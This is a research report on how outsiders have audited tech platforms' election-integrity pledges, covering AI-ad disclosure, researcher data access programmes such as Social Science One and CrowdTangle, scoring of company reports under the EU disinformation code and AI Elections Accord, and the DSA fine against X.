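Advertisers on Meta need not disclose cropping, resizing, sharpening or colour correction unless these edits change the ad's message, according to Adgully's *Meta asks advertisers to disclose*. Meta adds the disclosure to the ad and to its public archive. It said it would reject ads whose buyers failed to disclose, and might penalise repeat offenders.

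The rule depends on the buyer's honesty, as does the rule on declaring political ads. Nobody has audited it on the scale of the study that measured how many undeclared political ads Facebook missed. One obstacle, Gueorguieva and colleagues note, is that researchers cannot search Meta's and Google's archives automatically for altered media. A team at New York University searched them by hand and collected 71 examples of AI use in elections from the archives and other sources. *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, mentions county and state campaigns that had disclosed their use of digital tools in video ads on Meta's platforms. Some buyers therefore obeyed the rule, but this kind of collection cannot show how many ignored it.

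The best-documented case of weak enforcement is Hungary's 2026 election. Meta had said by then that it no longer sold political ads in the EU. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) found that a Facebook page called "Kutyakalandok" still ran 121 paid political ads between 20 February and 10 April, all promoting the same five AI-generated videos. Meta classified all 121 as political and removed ads one by one, but the page's operators kept publishing the same videos under new ad numbers, in 96 percent of observed cases on the same day. Meta evidently recognised the content, since it kept acting on it, and blocking the five videos would have stopped most of the campaign.

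American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads in 2026, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many carried no disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe this spending as television advertising, which Google's and Meta's rules do not cover. State laws covered some of it but did not guarantee disclosure either. In New York, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, released an ad in which AI-generated versions of the state's governor and New York City's mayor disparage themselves. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported that small text named Blakeman's campaign as the buyer, but the ad never mentioned AI, although state law requires it. The state's Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections in August.

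## Access to data for outside researchers

Test uploads and planted ads show how a platform treats a researcher's own material, but not how many voters saw an unlabelled fake or an undeclared ad, or whether a new rule reduced that number. Only the company has full records of who saw what. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes the same problem with the protections for teenagers that Meta recently agreed to introduce. It says independent researchers need data to establish whether the protections work, and that this data has become harder to get.

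Companies have promised data to outside researchers several times since 2018. Researchers can check fairly easily whether the data arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the data are complete.

### Social Science One

In April 2018, Facebook was under pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data through an academic's app. That month Schrage and Ginsberg (2018), in *Facebook Launches New Initiative to Help Scholars Assess Social Media’s Impact*, announced a new way for academics to study the company's effect on elections:

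1. A commission of scholars would choose the research questions.
2. The Social Science Research Council, a non-profit body, would organise peer review of proposals, and seven foundations would pay for the research.
3. The commission would select the researchers, but Facebook's privacy staff would also review any request for its data.
4. Researchers would analyse the data on Facebook's servers and publish without needing the company's approval.

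Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford devised a model for giving outside researchers access to Facebook's data, which they ran as Social Science One. It kept Facebook from choosing the researchers or vetoing their findings, but it gave nobody the power to make Facebook hand over the data.

In July 2018, Facebook promised the main dataset, on web links people shared. King and Persily expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty. By August 2019, the 83 scholars with funded projects had received only part of the data they had been told to expect, and some could not complete their research. According to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019), the foundations recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver by 30 September. The council said it would pay existing grants in full whatever happened.

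Facebook missed the deadline. That December, Social Science One's European advisers, with King and Persily, called the situation "untenable". The company had released a reduced dataset on about 32 million links, which the advisers described as "extremely limited in scientific value".

The delay had a legal cause as well as a technical one. King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* describes negotiations in which Facebook's view of privacy law kept getting stricter. The company sometimes argued that the EU's data protection law and its own settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, barred researchers from analysing individual users' data even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but they acknowledged that Facebook had just paid a $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica and would bear the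 consequences if their interpretation was wrong.

They settled on differential privacy, a set of techniques that add random noise to the figures and withhold some values so that nobody can work out what any one person did. The noise makes most findings less certain and can make small groups impossible to study.

*New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research* (Nayak, 2020) announced the release of data in February 2020 to 60 researchers at 30 universities. The dataset covered 38 million links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019, with figures on who had viewed, clicked and shared them. Facebook had kept its promise not to choose the researchers or approve their findings. But its 2018 announcement had said the project would help it understand elections in Brazil, India, Mexico and the United States, and all four were over by the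 time it released the data.

In September 2021 Facebook also admitted a serious error in the data, which left out American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. The company had told researchers that everyone was included, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021). Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the discrepancy, Feinberg reported in The Independent. Less than two years earlier, Giglietto was among the advisers who warned that all such research depended on trusting that the platforms had supplied complete and accurate data.

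Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) then repeated their study of bias in the dataset in an addendum, comparing the data with figures from the audience research firm Nielsen for December 2018. Fake news made up 10 percent of clicks in Facebook's original data, 7 percent in the corrected data and 2.5 percent in Nielsen's. Most of the remaining gap came from the 100-share cut-off, because people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they see. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so a deliberate omission seems unlikely. Allen and colleagues could measure the distortion only because they had a second source of data, which most researchers do not have.

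### The Ad Observatory

Researchers at New York University avoided this dependence by collecting data from users. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy launched the Ad Observatory in September 2020. By late October, more than 6,500 volunteers had installed its browser extension, which copied the political ads that Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded on 16 October that the project stop, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to the platform.

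Clark (2021) gave Facebook's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. Facebook's terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of data from the site, and the company had warned the researchers before they launched the extension. Clark wrote that the software evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected information about users who had not agreed to it. Facebook had also offered the researchers its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which it called more comprehensive, but they had declined.

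The researchers replied that volunteers chose to share limited, anonymous information about ads. Mozilla, which recommended the extension to Firefox users, had reviewed its code and consent process. It rejected the privacy objection in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy, said in *Researchers, Knight Institute Call on Facebook to Reinstate Researchers’ Accounts* (2021) that Facebook acted hours after Edelson told it that the two were studying disinformation about the Capitol attack.

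Clark had linked the decision to Facebook's settlement with the FTC. Within days, Samuel Levine, who led the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Levine said Facebook had by then acknowledged that its claim was inaccurate.

The timing is weaker evidence of a hidden motive because the dispute was already ten months old. But Facebook did nothing for eight months after its own deadline of 30 November 2020.

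The data Facebook offered could not have replaced the extension. Meta's *Research tools documentation* describes the targeting dataset as covering political, electoral and social issue ads since August 2020. Like the public archive, it therefore omits political ads that nobody marked as political, which a volunteer's browser can record. Meta paused new applications for access from 19 December 2025, according to its *Get access* page.

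### The 2020 election study

While Facebook was fighting the Ad Observatory, it was also running an ambitious study with academics it had invited. King and Persily recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who assembled a team of 17 outside researchers, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. The researchers secured the right to publish whatever they found, and Meta did not pay them.

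The researchers randomly assigned users who agreed to take part to either a group whose service changed or one whose service stayed the same. In separate experiments, they replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. In another, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, they had some people deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote.

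The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2023), the changes tested had large effects on what people saw but did not sway their political attitudes. Later research reported that leaving the platforms reduced political participation, mostly online. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reported that removing political ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

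Nick Clegg presented the results as evidence that Meta's platforms did little political harm. Some of the academics disagreed, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. They had good grounds, because an experiment that changes one feature for a few months, for users in one country, cannot show how years of Facebook have affected politics as a whole.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin independently observed the project throughout. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he discusses his judgement that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but not a model for future collaborations, because the researchers had "independence by permission" from Meta. He also said that Meta's staff had pushed to finish the feed experiments first because they expected them to show no big effects, according to the University of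 Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* So Meta could not suppress a finding, but it influenced which findings the public heard first.

The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures and the chronological feed experiment showed another limit. Courthouse News reported that when Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, looked into the objection from Bagchi and colleagues, Wagner told him that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta told him it had been forthcoming.

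Both accounts could be true, since a public announcement is much less useful to a researcher than a dated list of what changed and for whom. González-Bailón's team asked for those details and did not get them, even though the project's academics had better access to Facebook's data than any other outsiders.

Other researchers can at least check the published analyses. The data behind the papers are in an archive at the University of Michigan, according to Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025).

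### CrowdTangle and its replacement

Meta's CrowdTangle tool let journalists and researchers search public posts and see how many likes, comments and shares each had received. Meta had already stopped accepting new users when it closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. The European Commission and a bipartisan group of American lawmakers had warned that the closure was risky, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024).

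Meta offered the Meta Content Library instead, saying it was more comprehensive and would help the company meet new legal requirements on data sharing. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the library covers Facebook pages, groups and events, public profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers, and business and creator accounts on Instagram. Its programming interface returns up to 100,000 results per search.

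Far fewer people can use the Meta Content Library than could use CrowdTangle, the tool it replaced. Applicants must belong to a university or to a non-profit organisation whose main purposes include research, which excludes a reporter at a commercial newspaper. In a letter to US senators, Meta suggested that people without such an affiliation could use the statistics in its Business Suite, a product for advertisers, or work with a third party. Proof News and the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, investigated the new tool together and called it less transparent and less accessible in CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle*. In a May 2024 survey of 36 CrowdTangle users, about nine in ten said the closure would affect their work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta’s CrowdTangle Shutdown*. People who relied on CrowdTangle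 were probably more likely to answer, so the result can't be applied to all its users.

An outside body reviews applications to Meta's Content Library. The University of Michigan was the reviewer until December 2025, when the French data centre CASD took over and applications moved to a portal that Meta runs. Researchers using the programming interface must work in either Meta's secure environment or Michigan's. SOMAR (2026), the Michigan archive, announced that new users of its environment would pay $1,000 to start and $371 a month, or about $5,450 for the first year. These fees give researchers with small budgets a reason to work on Meta's servers, where the company controls the computers as well as the data.

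### The EU Code's vetting body

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, set up a working group to create the independent vetting body that platforms had promised, and agreed to fund, in the 2022 EU Code. Under EDMO's plan, the body could also review platforms' datasets and their documentation, and mediate disputes. Such a review might have revealed, before researchers published their results, that Facebook's data left out half of its American users.

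EDMO (2023) published a plan for the body in September 2023. An undated EDMO page, *Access to Data*, still describes the body as yet to be created. Meanwhile, the Digital Services Act made national regulators responsible for vetting researchers, so the companies no longer needed the body to decide who qualified.

In each of these cases the company could stop or delay the work, even when it had given up control over the findings.

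| Project | Who held the data | Who could stop the work | What outsiders could still establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Science One | Facebook | Facebook, by withholding data; the foundations, by withdrawing money | How widely shared links spread, and that half of US users were missing |
| Ad Observatory | The NYU researchers, from volunteers' browsers | Facebook, by closing accounts | Which ads the volunteers saw |
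| 2020 election study | Meta | Meta, by refusing access, though it could not block publication | The effects of single changes on users who took part |
| CrowdTangle | Meta | Meta, by closing the tool | How public posts performed, until August 2024 |
| EU Code's vetting body | The platforms | The platforms, by not funding it | Nothing through the body itself, which had no projects to vet |

### Access in 2026

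Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now gives researchers in the EU a legal right to apply for data that a platform has not chosen to share, which none of the voluntary projects did. A national regulator decides who qualifies. The law covers research on serious risks in the EU, including risks to elections, so it does not help researchers studying only an American or Brazilian election. In a talk that Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

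In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to the services that face the strictest duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed the chatbot as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services. The designation could eventually let researchers study what a chatbot tells voters without relying on test questions.

Outside the EU, access depends mostly on what companies offer and what researchers can pay. Until February 2023, academics could collect millions of tweets for free. A well-known 2018 study of how false news spreads used more than 4.5 million. At the prices Twitter introduced afterwards, a project of that size would need a $42,500-a-month plan, according to NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis*. Meta's dataset of shared links, which Social Science One spent twenty months obtaining, ends in October 2022.

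## Company progress reports and outside scoring

Companies held most of the data, so outsiders judging whether a pledge was working often had to rely mainly on the companies' own reports. Regulators, academics and campaign groups have been assessing those reports since 2019, and some have graded them. The grades mostly show how fully a company answered a set of questions. They are weaker evidence of what the company did, and almost no evidence of any effect on voters.

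### Monthly reports before the 2019 vote

In December 2018 the European Commission set out a plan to monitor the new EU Code closely with help from ERGA, the group of national media regulators, before the European Parliament elections of May 2019. From January to May, Facebook, Google and Twitter reported every month on the work most relevant to the election. The Commission published each report, and ERGA compared the companies' claims about political ads with what its members could find in the ad archives.

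The companies' annual reports followed on 29 October 2019, and the regulators meant to check them country by country. According to ERGA's 2020 report, they contained so little information about individual countries that there was hardly anything to check. On 11 November ERGA and the Commission sent the companies specific questions about 13 countries, but the answers, discussed at meetings on 3 December, were also general. ERGA had also asked twice, through the Commission, for raw data on all the ads each platform carried, so that it could test for itself how many political ads lacked a label, but the companies never supplied the data.

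The signatories also never appointed the outside reviewer they had promised for their annual reports. ERGA and European Commission staff both called this a breach of the code, although the staff wrote elsewhere in the same document that the signatories had been "unable" to engage a suitable organisation. This is one of the few cases in which outsiders could see, without any data, that nobody had kept a promise.

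The regulators had to rely on their own inquiries. Thirteen of them put the same questions to fact-checkers, universities, consumer groups and journalists, and tested the platforms' tools with ordinary user accounts. Some of what ERGA's members found is unlikely to appear in a company's own report. Twitter's ad archive, for example, was unavailable in Poland for the two weeks before the October 2019 national election and returned immediately after polling day. In Italy, a training programme meant to help young people understand disinformation reached 40 students from schools in Rome, who were supposed to pass on what they had learned.

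### Three assessments of the first year

ERGA's members called the code "unique and innovative" because online platforms had accepted nothing similar elsewhere, including in the United States, but they were less satisfied with how companies carried it out. Apart from the code's vague wording, their main complaint was that companies carried out the same commitment so differently that nobody could compare their efforts. On fact-checking, for example, Facebook paid outside organisations, Google offered software tools and some training, and Twitter had no regular arrangement.

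ERGA wanted a code with legal backing. It also proposed that companies open their raw data to regulators for one week every six months, with ERGA and the Commission picking the week at random. Companies would find it hard to prepare for a week they did not know in advance, and a week of data is a much smaller demand than permanent access.

Colliver's *Cracking the Code* combined the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's research on disinformation during the election with findings from Mozilla, the campaign group Who Targets Me and the French ambassador for digital affairs. Colliver credited the code with real progress on political advertising, but thought self-regulation without penalties had limited what it could achieve.

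Facebook's archive opened earliest and covered the most, but it missed many political ads. Its programming interface allowed researchers only about 171 requests per country per day, in an election for 751 seats. Google's interface was better, but it opened only on 2 May, about three weeks before the vote, and included few types of ad. Twitter's archive was limited too. Colliver did not assess the code's commitments on ad placement or on help for users, so this verdict covers three of the code's five parts.

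One test Colliver describes shows why a company's report is a poor substitute for trying to get around its rules. Facebook had set up a registration process to stop people from buying political ads in EU countries other than their own. Journalists working with Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, posed as foreign nationals and still bought political ads aimed at Dutch users. Facebook could truthfully have reported that it had a registration process, even though the process had not stopped them.

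Commission staff published their own assessment in September 2020. They drew on the companies' reports, ERGA's work, the Commission's report on the election and a study by the consultancy VVA. They credited the code with giving the EU its first archives of political ads and a regular forum for questioning the companies. They also listed some very large numbers as achievements, including these on fake accounts and spam:

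| Company | What it reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2.19 billion fake accounts disabled | January to March 2019 |
| Google | 10.8 million YouTube channels removed for spam, scams or misleading content | September 2018 to August 2019 |
| Twitter | 126 million accounts challenged | January to August 2019 |

The figures cannot be compared because they cover different periods and because challenging an account is not the same as removing it. They are also worldwide totals, and the same staff wrote that such totals made it impossible to evaluate precisely what the policies had done for the EU. They called the lack of data and of meaningful indicators a "fundamental shortcoming".

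Commission staff also raised a problem that better reporting cannot solve. Companies that sign a voluntary code take on the work of complying with it, but people who spread disinformation can move to platforms that have not signed. The staff thought this had happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when conspiracy videos surged on TikTok, which had not yet signed.

None of the three assessments recommended scrapping the code, and all of them wanted regulation to stand behind it.

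### Scoring 859 pages

Early in 2023 five companies published the first reports under the 2022 version of the code, using a common template. Mündges and Park, with seven colleagues, graded all 859 pages as follows:

1. They graded each measure separately.
2. Two people separately recorded whether the company had left out any information that the measure required, and whether it had left out any figures.
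3. They gave the answer an overall score of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good).
4. Mündges and Park settled disagreements and checked all the grades for consistency.

Some figures that a company did report also counted as missing, because the company gave only an EU-wide total where the code asked for national ones, or used a method that could not produce a reliable number.

| Company | Measures missing some information | Measures missing some figures | Average score |
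|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All five | 55% | 64% | 1.9 |

The average of 1.9 is just below "adequate". Twitter, which quit the code a few months later, accounts for part of the shortfall. It left many sections of its report empty and seems to have copied much of the rest from its website. Without Twitter, the average is 2.0 and the share of measures with missing figures falls from 64 to 58 percent. The other four companies' scores are within 0.2 points of each other, which is too close to rank them when scoring depends on judgement.

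The companies often answered a different question from the one in the template. When asked how it taught users to recognise disinformation, Meta described an Instagram campaign for young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote of its fact-checking labels that "we know this program is working" but gave little evidence. Google counted its worldwide funding for fact-checkers together with its support for those in the EU, so nobody could work out the EU share.

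Some of the figures were also doubtful. Microsoft gave numbers for four of the twelve manipulation techniques in the template. For fake followers on LinkedIn, it counted the fake accounts that had followed someone, so an account that followed fifty pages counted once. TikTok reported fake accounts equal to 0.0067 percent of its monthly active users, while Meta estimated about 5 percent for its own platforms, roughly 750 times as high. Mündges and Park found TikTok's number implausible but did not investigate it, and the two companies may have been counting different things.

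Scores also varied between the parts of the code:

| Part of the code | Measures missing some information | Measures missing some figures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising | 56% | 0% | 2.2 |
| Ad placement | 58% | 64% | 1.9 |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 56% | 94% | 1.9 |
| Help for users | 37% | 52% | 1.9 |
| Fact-checkers | 63% | 72% | 1.7 |
| Researchers | 83% | 89% | 1.6 |

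Political advertising scored best, but that score rests mainly on Google and Meta, because Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter banned political ads and had therefore opted out of most of these measures. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked, though they noted earlier research that had found TikTok's enforcement insufficient. TikTok later approved all 16 false election ads that Global Witness submitted in Ireland. A company can therefore ban political ads, fail to keep them out, and lose no points in this part of the scoring.

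### The missing measure of effect

Most of the code's figures are counts of company actions. The signatories missed their own deadline for the structural indicators, which would have measured the code's effect.

The delay is a broken promise, but the task is also hard. At least three designs existed by 2023. In its study for the Commission, VVA suggested recruiting a representative panel in each EU country and, with the members' consent, recording how often they used the hundred websites that fact-checkers considered the worst sources of disinformation. TrustLab's pilot used keyword searches. EDMO proposed a wider set of measures, including the size of the audience for disinformation, the money it earned and the companies' spending on fact-checking. Mündges and Park thought TrustLab's pilot was too small. They found parts of EDMO's proposal too vague and thought other parts repeated what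 the companies already had to report.

VVA's panels would come closest to recording what people see. But they would be expensive, and a list of websites would miss false posts by individuals, which reached millions of Americans on Facebook in 2020. Even a perfect panel would show only a trend, and because nobody took such measurements before the code began in 2018, it would be very hard to say how much of any change the code had caused.

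### EDMO's ratings for 2024

In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, a 2025 evaluation for EDMO, Botan and Meyer assessed the companies' reports for January to June 2024, a period that included that year's European elections. They rated eight commitments on help for users, researchers and fact-checkers, but none on political advertising or fake accounts, two of the subjects that matter most in an election.

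Two reviewers read the reports for each service, using the same list of questions, and judged how complete the answers were and whether anyone could verify them. The reviewers also checked the claims against outside sources where these existed.

| Commitment | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media literacy | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Tools to identify disinformation | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
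| Researchers' access to anonymised data | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Rules for access to sensitive data | Low | Low | Low | Partial |
| Cooperation with researchers | Partial | Low | Partial | Partial |
| Cooperation with fact-checkers | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Use of fact-checks in the service | Partial | Low | High | Partial |
| Information for fact-checkers | Low | Low | Low | Partial |

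Microsoft got the lowest rating every time, though Botan and Meyer advise interpreting this in light of the particular risks of its services, Bing and LinkedIn. TikTok's "high" rating for media literacy may be a mistake, because Botan and Meyer rate the same commitment "partial" in their detailed chapter.

They also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries between December 2024 and February 2025, asking how useful the companies' efforts had been in practice.

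| Experts' view of the company's help for | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Mixed | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Fact-checkers | Good | Poor | Good | Very poor |
| Researchers | Excellent | Very poor | Good | Poor |

The two sets of ratings differ most on data for researchers. TikTok got the best rating for its report because it had published its application process and figures on applicants from each country, but the experts rated its help for researchers "poor". One respondent had found that data from TikTok's interface did not match what researchers collected directly from the site. Meta's report was rated only "partial", yet the experts called its help "excellent".

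The survey is thin evidence for trusting the experts over the companies' own reports. Only 35 people gave usable answers about research, and the description of TikTok's data as "not useful" seems to come from one of them. The overall ratings also appear to depend on how many tools the respondents named, which favours Meta because more researchers study it. Two respondents named CrowdTangle, which Meta had closed months before the survey began.

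The fact-checkers' answers are also hard to interpret. Seventeen respondents had contracts with Meta, which may have made them kinder to the company. But during the survey, Mark Zuckerberg announced changes to Meta's fact-checking partnerships in the United States, which may have made them more critical.

### Three chances to report on the AI Elections Accord

The AI Elections Accord set no reporting schedule, so the Brennan Center tried to work out afterwards, in February 2025, what the 27 signatories had done. It used three occasions on which they could have given an account:

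- In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and a sponsor of the Honest Ads Act, wrote to the signatories asking how they were carrying out the accord.
- In September 2024 the accord's own website published progress updates from companies that chose to submit one.
- In December 2024 the Brennan Center wrote to all 27 itself.

Eighty-five percent gave Warner some information. Fewer than half submitted an update to the website, by the Brennan Center's count, and 12 answered its own request. (The AI Elections Accord site carries 14 statements, which would be just over half of 27. The Brennan Center does not explain the difference.)

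Warner may have received the most replies because a senator, who can call hearings and write laws, is harder to ignore than a policy institute. His letter also came first, and some companies may have felt that they had already answered. When the Brennan Center wrote in December, Google pointed to its September update for the accord, and ElevenLabs to an October statement.

The researchers then compared each answer with the accord's eight commitments. The Brennan Center describes three ratings:

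- "Met" meant that the company described specific actions covering most of what the accord suggested for that commitment.
- "Partial" meant that it described some actions, or only general ones.
- "Not met or no information provided" meant that it had submitted nothing, or had not mentioned the commitment.

The researchers' scoring choices favoured the companies. Commitments that made no sense for a company did not count against it, so the chip designer Arm, for example, was not expected to have a policy on deceptive posts. The researchers accepted every claim the companies made as true and used no outside evidence. They summed up each company's record using its best rating for each commitment from any of the three occasions.

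Even so, the answers covered an average of only 66.4 percent of the commitments, or a little over five of the eight. In the replies to Warner, which had no length limit, the average was 75 percent.

A company could receive a "not met" rating for a commitment it had kept but not reported. Companies that submitted no report account for 65.5 percent of these ratings, and a company that ignored one request could receive eight at once. The other 34.5 percent came from gaps in submitted reports. For instance, Anthropic's reply to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education, so the researchers rated that one "not met".

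Every "not met" rating reflects a company's silence, because the researchers did not look for evidence that any company had broken its word. The rating's full name allows for this, but readers are likely to remember only "not met."

### Full answers and empty ones

The Brennan Center gave Google two different ratings on the same commitment, public education. It rated Google's September update "partial". In that update, Google wrote that it supported "media literacy efforts" to build resilience and understanding of generative AI. Google's reply to Warner was rated "met". It listed panels with election information on several Google services, €25 million for media literacy programmes and support for an international fund for fact-checkers. Google described its work better in the reply, but had not necessarily done more. The Brennan Center's two accounts also differ on the €25 million, which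 its main article says went to the fact-checking fund.

X was much vaguer, telling Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform" without saying what those teams did. Stability AI, whose image tool had made misleading election pictures for CCDH's researchers that year, cited its membership of an industry group as evidence of cooperation but named nothing it had contributed. According to the Brennan Center, general statements like these helped produce the large number of "partial" ratings, so a company could earn more credit for a vague statement than for saying nothing.

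The Brennan Center also published the emails it received. Amazon (2025) wrote about data encryption, a certificate for managing AI risks, and testing for chemical and nuclear dangers. It never mentioned elections, partly because the Brennan Center's message had also asked about the AI safety commitments that Amazon made to the White House in 2023. One passage was relevant to the accord. It described hidden watermarks in Amazon's new image and video models, but Amazon called those models "recently announced" in January 2025, after the year covered by the accord had ended.

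Some of the September updates read like advertising. Nota, which makes AI software for newsrooms, wrote that it had signed up dozens of television stations, newspapers and magazines as customers. LG AI Research presented a new chatbot as progress against election deception because it cites its sources, although the chatbot was an office assistant for LG group employees. The Brennan Center still praised LG's responsiveness because it was one of six signatories that had answered all three requests.

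Microsoft's update was among the most detailed. The company had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people involved in politics, and had opened a website where candidates and election authorities could report deceptive AI content. Its public awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and led to almost 3 million "engagements", or fewer than one for every 100 people reached.

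These are specific claims that someone with access to Microsoft's records could check. But even this update leaves out the numbers that would show whether the work helped: how many reports of deceptive content Microsoft had received, how quickly it had dealt with them, and how many had identified actual fakes.

### What a score can establish

Reading reports closely can show whether a company reported at all, whether it answered the question and whether it gave figures comparable with other companies'. It can also expose a number that looks wrong, as it did with TikTok's fake accounts. Under the EU Code, these findings also bear on whether a company kept its pledge, because reporting was itself one of the promises. Twitter broke its pledge when it filed a largely blank report. The accord's signatories had promised only to be open with the public, for instance by publishing their policies,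 so a company that ignored the Brennan Center's email did not clearly break its pledge.

Scores can show change over time only if someone applies the same method again. Mündges and Park designed their method for reuse, but Botan and Meyer used different questions, a different scale and fewer commitments. Comparing their ratings with the 2023 scores therefore cannot show whether the reports improved.

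A score cannot show that a report is true, and some companies with good reports have done badly in tests. OpenAI and Microsoft answered all three requests about the accord, but in spring 2024 CCDH had generated misleading election images with both companies' tools. The test results do not make the companies' reports false, and both may have improved their tools before writing them. But a reader who saw only the ratings would not have known about the problem.

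If more depended on the scores, companies would have a stronger reason to improve their written answers instead of the work they describe. Large companies can already afford staff who answer questionnaires well. The scores measure openness, so a company that fully discloses that its policy failed should score highly. That is a good reason not to read the scores as a ranking of the companies' behaviour.

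Verifying the reports would require an audit. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent auditors, overseen by a board of academics and civil society experts. This would avoid the weakness of the 2018 EU Code, which left signatories to choose their own reviewer and produced no review. The plan would still depend on companies agreeing to pay and to open their records.

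Most of the scoring also came too late to affect the elections it covered. ERGA's full report appeared in May 2020, a year after the European vote, and EDMO's ratings for the first half of 2024 appeared in June 2025. The Brennan Center published its findings three months after the US presidential election. The monthly reports of early 2019 were thin and hard to verify, but regulators received them early enough to ask the companies for improvements before the European vote.

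## Withdrawals, expiry and replacement by law

Reviewers can assess whether a company is keeping a pledge only while the company remains committed to it. By the end of 2026, few of the pledges made between 2016 and 2024 still applied in their original form. Companies had withdrawn from some or dropped the parts they disliked, one pledge had expired, and the EU had made others legally binding.

| Pledge | How it ended | When | What applies now |
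|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's commitments under the EU Code | The company left | May 2023 | The Digital Services Act (DSA) |
| AI Elections Accord | Its term ran out | End of 2024 | Separate statements by some signatories |
| Meta's fact-checking programme in the US | Meta ended it | Announced January 2025 | Notes written by users |
| Google's and LinkedIn's fact-checking commitments under the EU Code | The companies dropped them and kept others | January 2025 | The rest of the code |
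| The EU Code as a purely voluntary text | The EU recognised it under the DSA | July 2025 | The same code, with yearly audits |
| Google's and Meta's promises on political ads in the EU | A law took effect, and both companies said they would stop selling the ads | October 2025 | The law, for anyone who still sells them |

### Twitter's exit and the case against X

Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, announced in a Twitter post on 26 May 2023 that the company had left the EU Code. Twitter had not confirmed the decision when Euronews' *Bye bye birdie* (2023) appeared three days later.

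Breton replied that "obligations remain" (The Irish Times, *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says*, 2023). From 25 August 2023 the DSA would bind every platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not it had signed the code. Twitter therefore no longer had to file the code's half-yearly reports, but it would still have to comply with the DSA.

The law worked slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation of the company, by then called X, on 18 December 2023. It imposed a fine of €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first finding that a company had broken the DSA, as Associated Press' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, gives the three grounds:

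- X sold its blue checkmark, which looked like proof of identity, to anyone who paid, without checking who they were.
- Its ad archive contained errors and was hard to use, so researchers could not study the risks of its advertising.
- Researchers could not get independent access to its data, and its application procedure was full of obstacles.

Twitter had volunteered to do much of what X was now accused of failing to do. It opened an ad archive in 2018, and in 2022 it signed a code with a chapter on data for researchers. The fine is fairly good evidence that a legal duty can be enforced against a company that has abandoned a voluntary promise. But none of the three grounds for the fine concerns false posts or an election. The Commission had also been examining how X dealt with information manipulation and the risks of its recommendation software. That inquiry was still open in January 2026,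 when the Commission extended it and began another into Grok, X's built-in chatbot, over sexually explicit fake images, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

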